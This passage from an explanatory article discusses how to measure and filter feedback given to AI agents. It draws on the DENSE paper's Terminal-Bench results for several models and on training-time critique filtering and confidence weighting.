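If the aim is to help the actor, a developer can measure that directly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DENSE*, define the usefulness of feedback as the average change in the recipient's success:

usefulness = average of (success with feedback − success on the first attempt)

An agent attempts a task, and a feedback method turns the record of that attempt into advice. The system then resets the environment, and the agent tries again, keeping only the advice. Every task gets a second attempt, including those the agent has already solved, so luck alone would leave the average unchanged.

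The team's own method, DENSE, gives feedback without access to the outcome of the first attempt. A model divides the record of that attempt into subtasks, condenses repeated attempts, and notes what worked, the evidence for it and what remains to be done. In one task, an agent had found both halves of a password but never wrote the password to the required file. With DENSE's feedback, Kimi K2.6 completed the task in three tool calls. With the other kinds of feedback, it made 25 to 47 calls and never created the file.

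The table compares DENSE with giving the agent only its full record and with giving it that record plus the true test results. The comparison covers 89 Terminal-Bench tasks (81 for DeepSeek), each repeated three times.

| Agent | First attempt | Full record | Full record and test results | DENSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 44.6% | 38.6% | 44.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.4% | 63.8% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
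| GPT-5.5 | 68.5% | 72.3% | 83.9% | 75.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.3% | 46.1% | 53.9% | 50.9% |

Accurate test results, given together with the long record, raised GPT-5.5's success by 15.4 points but MiniMax's by only 0.4. The record alone lowered MiniMax's success by 6.0 points, and adding the test results then raised it by 6.4. Entirely accurate feedback can therefore be of little use to a particular agent because of how it is presented.

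A false complaint can still be useful if it prompts an actor to recheck its work and find a different mistake. A filter trained to predict truth should withhold that complaint, while one trained to predict usefulness should pass it.

Usefulness is much harder to label, though. If a critique raises an actor's chance of success from 40% to 60%, a developer needs about 100 runs with it and 100 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the label may be wrong for another actor. Liu and colleagues avoid most of these runs by averaging over many tasks. The average shows which feedback method is better, but not which individual messages to pass to the actor. Their feedback also arrives between attempts, so it can't interrupt a run that is going well.

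### Filtering during training

Training pipelines can often filter feedback by its results. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) keep a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful. They include the second check because a model may correct its answer for reasons unrelated to the critique.

When no outcome check is available, a pipeline can give doubtful feedback less weight. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, train a model on questions that it writes and judges itself. They multiply each update from an answer by the question's quality score, the model's confidence in that score and its confidence in its verdict on the answer. The weight never falls below 0.1, so uncertain feedback still has some influence. In one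 example, a mistaken approval got the minimum weight, while a confident and correct one got 0.67. (Some of the reported scores are implausibly high, such as 95% on a broad knowledge test for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the idea is more informative than the results.)

Neither method transfers easily to a running agent. A developer can shrink a training update to a tenth of its size but can't scale down a message's effect on an actor in the same way. An outcome check works in training because the developer chooses tasks with known answers, but users mostly give agents tasks whose answers they don't yet have. Coding agents with thorough tests are a partial exception, because the tests can often replace the critic's verdict.
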